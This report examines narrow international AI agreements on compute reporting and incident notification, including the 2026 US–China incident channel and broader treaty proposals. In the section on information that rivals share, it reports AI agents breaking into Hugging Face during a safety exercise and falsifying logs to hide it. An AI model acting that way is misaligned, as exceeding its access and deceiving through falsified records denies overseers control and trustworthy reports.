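# The design and evaluation of narrow AI treaties on compute reporting and incident notification

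## What is a narrow AI treaty?

A narrow AI treaty is an agreement between governments on one limited matter concerning artificial intelligence, such as compute reporting or incident notification. Under a reporting agreement, governments tell each other about their large computing facilities and the computing power they have. Under a notification agreement, they warn each other when a serious AI incident has occurred or is under way. These agreements are narrow because they do not restrict how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

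### Treaties and political commitments

In international law, a treaty is any agreement that meets four conditions set out in the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, and they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties. The agreement must be in writing and governed by international law. Governments have also called such agreements conventions, protocols and charters, but broadly the same rules apply whatever the title.

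A government usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and then ratification. Where the treaty calls for ratification, signing does not bind the state to the treaty, but the state must from then on refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. Between the two steps, the government can win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires. A treaty on computing facilities could require a good deal of legislation, since private companies own most of the facilities and a ministry needs legal power to question them. The obligations begin when the treaty enters into force. Treaties with many parties commonly require a set number of ratifications before that happens, and some also require that particular kinds of state be among the ratifiers. The drafters of an AI treaty could, for instance, require ratification by both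 the United States and China before the treaty takes effect.

A political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not binding under international law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is working on guidance about such texts. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported that the Commission's drafting committee had defined such a text as a written agreement that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. Whether a text is binding depends on what the participants intended. A clause stating that the text is not binding is normally enough to show their intention, but other clauses may contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers weigh the evidence of intention as a whole. US federal regulations (eCFR) use the Final Act of the Helsinki Conference, a Cold War text on security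 and cooperation in Europe, as their example of a document with only political or moral weight.

Non-binding texts may carry significant moral and political incentives to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*, but in the United States they do not change existing legal authorities. So a US administration that made a political commitment to list the country's data centres would need existing legal power to question their owners, or would have to ask Congress for new laws.

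### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built to do very large numbers of simple calculations at once. A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses many computers, along with their power supply, cooling and network cables. In a training run, a developer uses these computers to adjust an AI model's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, until the model performs well.

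A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses Nvidia's H100 as its reference chip. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second in a common number format. Sixteen H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would need about a week at full speed to complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP. They would need two years for 10^24 FLOP and two centuries for 10^26.

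The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the scientific assessment named in its title. A run of that size needs many thousands of expensive, specialised chips working together, which take up space and draw a great deal of power. Many treaty proposals focus on compute because governments can count chips and find the buildings that house them, whereas they have no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

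### Information, conduct and limits

An AI agreement can require parties to share information, follow conduct rules or observe limits. A party can share information through a declaration, which is its own statement of what it has or does, or an incident notification, which promptly warns the others that something has gone wrong. A conduct rule governs how a party, or a company under its laws, does its work. For example, it might require testing a model before release or protecting the model's parameters from theft. A limit is a point that nobody may pass, either at all or without permission. Caps on training compute, pauses, bans and licensing of advanced AI are all limits, and this report calls them "core restrictions".

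A narrow AI treaty requires its parties to share information but omits the core restrictions of a broader treaty. It may also impose a few other duties that information sharing depends on, such as keeping an office open day and night to receive warnings.

A treaty can use the same compute threshold to require reporting or to limit training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recounts that the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting requirements on developers who trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the same figure were a cap, developers would have to stop training when they reached it. A duty to report a training run before it starts also becomes a limit if the body that receives the report may refuse consent.

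### Three proposals with core restrictions

The easiest way to see what a narrow treaty leaves out is to look at broader proposals. The earliest of the three discussed here, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It drafts a treaty with two compute thresholds. Above 10^24 FLOP, each state would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, it would require developers to show that they were following safeguards such as security rules and outside audits. The treaty would also ban human-level AI regardless of compute. Each state would enforce the treaty within its own borders, report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips, and promise to negotiate later over independent inspectors and an international agency. These enforcement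 provisions are limited for so broad a ban. The thresholds are also out of date. The largest training runs now exceed the proposed cap about a hundredfold, and Miotti expected the thresholds to come down over time because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, in which restrictions depend on test results. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose a compute threshold and revise it. Models above the threshold would undergo audits during development, and if the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. States would be ultimately responsible for enforcement. They would check on one another by tracking sales of AI hardware, monitoring power use to find undeclared data centres, and inspecting sites, possibly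 through an international body.

This design is attractive because it stops only what the institutes judge dangerous, but its weakness is that it relies on those judgments. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report the UK institute's view that present tests cannot certify a system as safe, so two governments could look at the same results and disagree about whether a pause was due.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted an agreement that goes much further. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because they would gradually make any compute limit meaningless. Any group of chips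 more powerful than sixteen H100s must be kept in a declared facility open to monitoring. If the agreement's executive council calls for an inspection of a suspected site, the government has 24 hours to admit inspectors. The parties may impose sanctions on violators and, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures. Scholefield and colleagues concede that their treaty may require a shift in how the public and policymakers see the risk. In the meantime, they call for reporting duties on cloud computing companies and procedures for reporting AI incidents. Both groups want core restrictions, but treat transparency and reporting as steps governments could take first.

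All three proposals include reporting duties. Miotti's has the hardware declarations and a hotline between national leaders for AI emergencies. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each party would file a register of its larger chip clusters, with location, type and quantity, and update it at least every 90 days. A clause like this would be roughly a narrow treaty if adopted on its own, though its purpose would change. In the full agreement, the register helps inspectors make sure that nobody is training above the cap. As a separate treaty, it would show governments how much computing power the others have and let them decide how to respond.

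### Depth, participation, compliance and effectiveness

Suppose a treaty has one working article, which requires each government to send the others a yearly list of its large data centres. We can ask four different questions about such a treaty, and much confusion comes from answering one with evidence about another.

Depth is how far a treaty requires parties to depart from what they would have done without it. If an article requires governments to list their data centres, a government whose companies already announce every new site would have to change almost nothing. A government that runs secret data centres for its military would have to reveal them, so for that government the same article is deep. If the drafters exempt military sites, the article becomes much shallower. Depth is separate from narrowness, which concerns the range of subjects a treaty covers, so a treaty on a single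 subject can still be deep.

Participation refers to which states join a treaty. The number of parties can mislead, because sixty states with no large data centres would have nothing to report. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development, so a treaty between those two alone would cover far more of that development than one among the sixty.

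Compliance is conduct that matches what the treaty requires, whatever the reason for it. A party that must submit a list of sites complies if the list is complete and arrives on time. Other governments can see at once if the list is late, but detecting missing sites requires some form of verification, meaning a way for other parties to check that a declaration is true and complete.

Effectiveness is the change that the treaty causes, which can differ greatly from the rate of compliance. If a treaty has forty parties and thirty-eight send full lists of their sites, compliance is 95 per cent. But if thirty-five of the thirty-eight would have published the same lists anyway, the treaty has produced only three. This would not be unusual, because governments tend to join treaties they would have obeyed in any case. A treaty can also have an effect where compliance fails. A government that used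 to disclose nothing and now sends a list with a third of its sites missing is in breach, yet its neighbours know more than they did before. Even when a treaty changes behaviour, it may not solve the problem it was meant to address. If the aim was to stop rivals from overestimating each other's computing power, the lists achieve it only if the estimates improve.

These four qualities trade off against one another. Drafters can usually attract more parties and get a better compliance record by requiring less, but this reduces the treaty's depth and probably its effect.

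A government offered the data-centre treaty has to decide which data centres count as large, whether to include military sites, and who may read the lists. It also has to decide why it should sign at all, given that the other parties may want quite different things from AI and that the treaty restrains none of them. Some years later, somebody will ask whether the treaty worked, and knowing that the parties filed their declarations on time won't be enough to tell. AI agreements of this kind are too new to have a record of their own, so most of the evidence on whether they work comes from older treaties on nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks, naval incidents, weapons and pollution.

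## Which narrow AI agreements exist today?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. This is the closest the two leading AI powers have come to a narrow AI agreement. Its text is one sentence, which each government published in its own version. No publicly known agreement between governments covers compute reporting. Other international texts on AI mention incidents or ask companies for reports, but they do not oblige one government to warn another about an incident.

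### Talks between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, according to a history by Fudan University in Shanghai. The two governments held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this to the two sides' different aims. China treated the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated earlier climate talks. The US National Security Council and State Department, which led for Washington, treated it more as a specialised channel for managing risk.

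In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political commitment resembles a narrow treaty in that it covers a single matter, but it is a rule of conduct and gives neither government new information about the other. The leaders did not define human control, and neither side can inspect the other's launch procedures. The commitment also required little of Washington, which had already promised in the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. It is hard to judge from outside whether it required more of Beijing.

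According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, there were no official talks on AI for more than two years after the Geneva round. Talks returned to the agenda in May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The official report, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), is two paragraphs long and gives no date, agenda or list of participants for it.

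By early September, the US and China were preparing for their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Bessent focused on creating an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the next summit.

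### The two versions of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gave the US account of the results late on the last evening. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) followed the next day, with AI as the seventh of eight items. The table sets the Chinese wording beside the American wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

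| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
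| Incident channel | Agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials probably negotiated them together. One small difference could matter, which is that the American version refers to superintelligence and the Chinese version to AI. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, which would exclude today's models. Trump evidently means AI in general, since he wants "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to the new term. China's foreign ministry told reporters only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and used "AI" in its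 own text. The two governments can run a hotline without agreeing on a term, but a binding treaty would need a single definition.

The agreement looks like a political commitment. Neither government has published a signed joint document, and neither account includes a clause on ratification or entry into force. The Chinese heading, "deliverables and understandings", suggests the ministry did not regard the list as a treaty. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

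Trump set limits on the arrangement almost at once, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up its work to a rival (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A bare warning that an incident has occurred is compatible with this position, but a useful account of how it happened might not be, since it could reveal how an American model works.

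### From Washington to Shenzhen

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, covers the speech. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Comparing testing methods would go beyond the September wording, which covered only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The channel would let each side alert the other to "serious incidents"; neither September text included the qualifier "serious". Bessent said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings.

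Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Xinhua reported this as Xi's own view and mentioned neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole rather than for AI specifically. The US government had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the summit in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

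The American account of the meeting comes mainly from interviews and press remarks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. If both governments confirmed this, it would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to armed force in general. Xinhua's report includes only Xi's general remark about human control, so for now the wider commitment rests on Bessent's description alone.

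On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders took different positions. The next day Trump told the White House press corps that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This is compatible with his rejection of global regulation, since a president can refuse worldwide rules and still want a private bargain with one rival. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no information on what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. "Guardrails" could mean the incident channel, a shared testing standard, or a limit on what companies may build. Until the two governments publish a text, the announcement adds no terms that anyone could comply with.

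### What the two governments left open

When the September agreement was made, Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two governments could read Bessent's phrase "serious incidents" differently. One might include a spy's theft of a model's parameters, while the other might count only a system that its developer can no longer control. Without an agreed trigger, a government that stays silent can always claim that the event was not serious enough to report.

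Neither text names an office that would send or receive a warning. It is also unclear which US department would lead, because the Treasury led the 2026 talks and the National Security Council and State Department led those of 2024. Before the summit, the Asia Society argued in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that leaders need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Without these, it said, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". The Chinese text also includes a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Either arrangement could cover an accident involving a military AI system, but officials in each capital working under one could assume that the other applied.

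The duties of companies are equally unclear. Private developers run most of the leading models and would often be the first to learn of an incident, yet neither text requires them to tell their own government. US policy in 2026 relies heavily on cooperation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Officials who have seen a model before release may still not hear about an accident six months later, and the US government cannot use the channel to notify China of an incident it does not know about.

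Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open or reported using it. After Bessent's speech, the US broadcaster VOA noted that he had not made clear whether the channel was operational. The status of the dialogue is also unclear. The Korea Times took the exchange promised for November to mean the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said the summit would advance the dialogue. Xinhua, however, did not identify the summit as that exchange in its account. Governments sometimes keep such contacts quiet, so public silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened. The next likely occasion for news is the December summit in Miami of the G20, a group of large economies, where Reuters expected Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

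### A broad treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced a treaty on AI that is meant to be legally binding. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. China did not take part in the negotiations. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the convention before it enters into force, and this had not happened by mid-2025.

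The convention covers a broad subject but also has broad exemptions. Parties must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law, through measures on issues such as transparency, discrimination and remedies for people harmed by AI systems. National defence is exempt, and a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, each party may either apply the convention's principles directly or address the risks through other suitable measures.

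These exemptions exclude much of what a narrow AI treaty would address. The convention does not cover military data centres or, in most cases, training runs for unreleased models. Parties must report periodically to a conference of the parties on what they have done to apply the convention. They must also exchange useful information about AI's significant effects on human rights and democracy "as appropriate", which lets each government choose what to send and when. A government could therefore comply fully without ever disclosing a chip count or giving prompt warning of an accident.

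### Voluntary reports from companies

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Participating organisations answer a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms, submitted the first reports.

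The framework shows that governments can agree on common questions and that some leading developers will answer them in public. Its original questions concern methods, such as how an organisation assesses risks, secures its systems and manages incidents. A company could therefore describe its incident procedure without disclosing any incident it had handled. The questionnaire did not require companies to declare their chips or training compute, and the OECD does not audit the answers. Participation is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can decline to take part.

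Political support for the process may also be weakening. The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues noted that the texts from the leaders' summit in Évian, France, the following month did not mention the process. The summit's AI discussions did cover sharing information about incidents. Hiroshima reporting is fundamentally different from a narrow treaty because companies report publicly on themselves and governments take on no obligations to each other.

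### Two proposals for wider agreement

On 22 September 2026, three days before the United States and China announced their channel, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of the most capable AI models. They included the German chancellor and the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore. According to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026), the group asked companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. It asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asked UN member states to consider creating a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities pass agreed thresholds.

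Only the request to share incident reports would fit within a narrow treaty. Mandatory testing is a conduct rule, and a body that verified compliance with standards would be a much larger undertaking. The statement is a call for action, so the signatories have not bound themselves to send each other reports by any date. Stanciuc also lists governments that did not sign, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. The United States and China matter most. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's finding that they have roughly 75 and 15 per cent, respectively, of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. Because companies sell AI models everywhere, the signatories could still share useful reports about accidents and misuse in their own countries. They would have less to report about failures during development, which mostly takes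 place elsewhere.

Britain is trying to bring in the absent powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact and said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes all six of the absentees just named, which makes it a better forum than a coalition of willing states. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are political commitments. The compact is still a proposal without an agreed text, and it is unclear whether "disclosure" would mean companies informing the public or governments informing each other.

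### No agreement on compute reporting

None of these instruments requires a government to declare its data centres, chips or large training runs to another government. The UN panel's figures on computing power rest on researchers' estimates because states do not file declarations that could be added up.

The nearest existing duties are in domestic and European law. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has no matching duty to inform the American or Chinese government. Executive Order 14110 imposed a comparable duty on developers in the United States until Trump revoked it in January 2025.

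Governments have also begun to cooperate on AI hardware without reporting what hardware they own. Pax Silica, a US-led group with 24 signatories, is based on a nonbinding declaration about secure supply chains for semiconductors and AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, the US State Department plans to fund a system that records the origin of semiconductors and other goods to speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. Such a system could show that a shipment of chips passed through a port, but not how many chips a country had or how they were being used.

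| Instrument | Parties or supporters | Legal force | Subject | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Political commitment | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Definition of control, exchange of information, verification |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Political commitment | Exchange of views on AI; contact about incidents | Triggers, responsible offices, duties of companies, compute reporting |
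| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include the United States, United Kingdom and European Union; China took no part in the talks | Binding on states that ratify, once in force; not in force in mid-2025 | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National defence, most unreleased research, compute reporting, prompt incident warnings |
| Hiroshima reporting, from 2025 | G7 governments; companies that volunteer | Voluntary | Companies' risk management practices | Compute figures, lists of incidents, audits, duties between governments |
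| Call on frontier AI, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | Political statement | Testing, shared incident reports, a possible new body | The United States and China; any dated duty to report |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | United States and 23 other signatories | Political commitment | Supply chains for semiconductors and AI | Declarations of chip stocks, data centres or training runs |
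| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Britain, seeking support in the G20 | Proposal only | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks, beneficial use | An agreed text and participants |

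## Why would governments with different aims sign a treaty that leaves out the main restrictions?

Governments that want limits on advanced AI and governments that oppose them can both use warnings about accidents, so both may sign a treaty that provides such warnings. This is the simplest explanation for narrow treaties, but there are others. Signing may require little of a government and bring it public credit. Each side may expect the treaty to lead to a different outcome. A small deal may relieve pressure for a larger one, and limits may need more monitoring than rivals will accept. One government may have several of these reasons for signing. The reasons also matter afterward, because a government that wanted the information will probably put more effort into the agreement than one that wanted public credit.

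### Information that both rivals can use

In 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA reported that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident, according to Xiao of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

If agents like these shut down a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would want to know quickly what had happened, whatever they thought about caps on training compute. Officials in Washington would want to tell them, because the warning could help the United States as much as China. Xiao warns that a government with little time and little trust could mistake a technical failure for an attack and retaliate.

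A government that exchanges compute reports with a rival gains by learning what the rival has but loses something by disclosing its own position. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that rivals are most likely to accept mutual warning of large training runs when neither can be certain that a temporary lead will last. If a lead could become permanent, the country behind might still welcome advance notice, but the country ahead would weaken its own advantage by giving it. The United States and China have so far agreed to contact each other about incidents but not to report compute, which fits this pattern, although one pair of governments is weak evidence.

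### Low cost and public credit

Notification adds less work where governments already require companies to report incidents at home, because those governments only have to pass some of the reports on. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including theft of a model's parameters, and New York's RAISE Act requires them to report within about 72 hours. Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting of serious incidents, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

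Leaders may also want the credit for signing. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad try to explain why democracies sign so many environmental agreements that lack effective monitoring or enforcement. They argue that leaders who face re-election tend to negotiate overambitious treaties that states might not fully carry out.

This theory only partly fits the September agreement. The incident channel has no monitoring or enforcement, but it is hardly overambitious. Trump is in his last term and Xi faces no competitive election, though credit can be useful for other reasons. When Trump announced "joint guardrails" in November, midterm voters from both parties had just shown they opposed unchecked data-centre growth, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, KJZZ reported. Even without details, an announcement could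 address some of those worries. The timing suggests that this was a motive but doesn't prove it.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes how participants in legal disputes who disagree about principle can still agree on a result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it. They leave the deeper questions alone, and if they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

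AI policy researchers have applied the idea to the divide between people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about much more capable future systems. Both camps might support the same rule on publishing risky research, one to protect vulnerable groups now and the other to guard against long-term dangers. This approach suits cases where action is urgent and the underlying dispute will not end soon. But the agreement may break down over a case that the parties had understood differently, and vague principles may hide their disagreement without committing them to any action.

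Arms control offers a precedent. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. Its main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. The treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage.

American supporters of AI talks with China also have different aims. The Brookings commentary calls for a technical exchange without bargaining. It quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, but also wants safety talks that would place some constraints on Chinese development. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends an emergency line as part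 of an effort to slow frontier development in both countries. People who hold any of these views could support an incident channel.

The September text, however, does the reverse of what Sunstein describes. The two governments agreed on a general phrase and left the particulars open. Under Sunstein's approach, they would start with specific events that both would want to hear about, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network, and put off the argument about what makes AI dangerous in general.

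### A worked example

Suppose a government signs a treaty if b + p·v − c is above zero. Here b is the direct benefit, such as useful warnings, and c is the cost. The government estimates a probability p that restrictions will follow, and it puts a value v on them, which is negative if it opposes them. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose each party gets a direct benefit b of 1 from the treaty, at a cost c of 0.3. A supporter of restrictions puts the chance p that the treaty leads to them at 0.3 and their value v at 10, so it gains 1 + 3 − 0.3 = 3.7. An opponent puts p at 0.05 and v at −10, so it gains 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Both sign, but the opponent's margin is small. It would refuse if it put p above 0.07, because its expected loss from restrictions would then exceed the direct benefit minus the cost, which is 0.7.

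| Change to the example | Supporter's gain | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| A clause promising later limits raises the supporter's p to 0.6 and the opponent's to 0.15 | 6.7 | −0.8 |
| Intrusive monitoring raises c to 0.6 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
| The treaty has no direct benefit, so b = 0 | 2.7 | −0.8 |
| Neither party expects restrictions to follow, so p = 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A clause promising later limits makes the treaty more attractive to governments that want restrictions, but it can prevent an agreement. Drafters who hope for restrictions may therefore do better to leave them out of the text.

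Both parties would still sign if they agreed that p was 0.05, because the direct benefit is enough to keep the opponent in. A treaty depends on a disagreement about the future only when its direct benefit is smaller than its cost. In that case the supporter must believe that signing makes restrictions more likely and the opponent must believe the opposite, so at least one of them is wrong.

### A small deal to avoid a larger one

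An opponent of restrictions might sign to make them less likely. We can allow for this by treating p as the change in the probability of restrictions that signing causes. If the opponent thinks signing makes restrictions 5 percentage points less likely, p is −0.05 and the treaty is worth 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 to it, up from 0.2. A supporter with the same expectation would gain only 0.2, and would refuse to sign if it expected a drop of more than 7 points.

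In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. A government under such pressure could point to a hotline as proof that it was acting.

There is little direct evidence that either government reasoned this way. On 8 September, before the incident channel existed, Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Later that month he said AI labs "can slow down anytime they want to", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He was openly refusing limits and putting the responsibility on companies, and he didn't need a small deal as an excuse. The Center for American Progress asked for an emergency line, so at least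 some supporters of slower development do not seem to fear that one would weaken their case.

### Why limits need more monitoring than rivals will accept

Governments may also leave limits out because they cannot safely check them. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three. Daley recounts that the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

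Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though limits could spare both the expense of an arms race, because inspections can reveal too much. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in, but a team that confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and a rival that wants to prevent it. A deal without inspections is possible only if

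δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Secret arming costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it succeeds, the cheat gets G more than it would under punishment. On the left, S is the total value that the two sides save by keeping the deal instead of arming or fighting, so it is the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses this reward if the arming succeeds, because everyone then knows about it, or if the arming has not yet succeeded but the rival detects it, which happens with probability τ. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, makes later gains count for less.

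Spies and satellites sometimes provide enough monitoring (τ). When they do not, the arming state has to supply information or admit inspectors, which may also improve the rival's prospects in a war or an arms race. Monitoring then has to reveal enough for the rival to trust the deal, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it learns. If building that trust requires more monitoring than the arming state can safely allow, no deal is possible. In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections do not affect either side's military prospects, however tempting it is to cheat.

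Coe and Vaynman test this on several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have checked whether they had. British leaders feared that inspectors would discover how low the country's military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces, because inspectors could have helped the United States overthrow him.

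In their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped an earlier American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time. American officials instead devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of global arming over the past two centuries, so the problem is clearly important. But Coe and Vaynman picked the cases for their variety, and domestic politics or ambition may explain many other failures.

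A cap on AI training would face a similar obstacle. Daley notes that a monitor might need chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training workload to check whether a run stayed below a threshold. The monitor could also use this information to learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute and which sites do national-security work. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better sensors do not always help, because they can also make espionage more effective.

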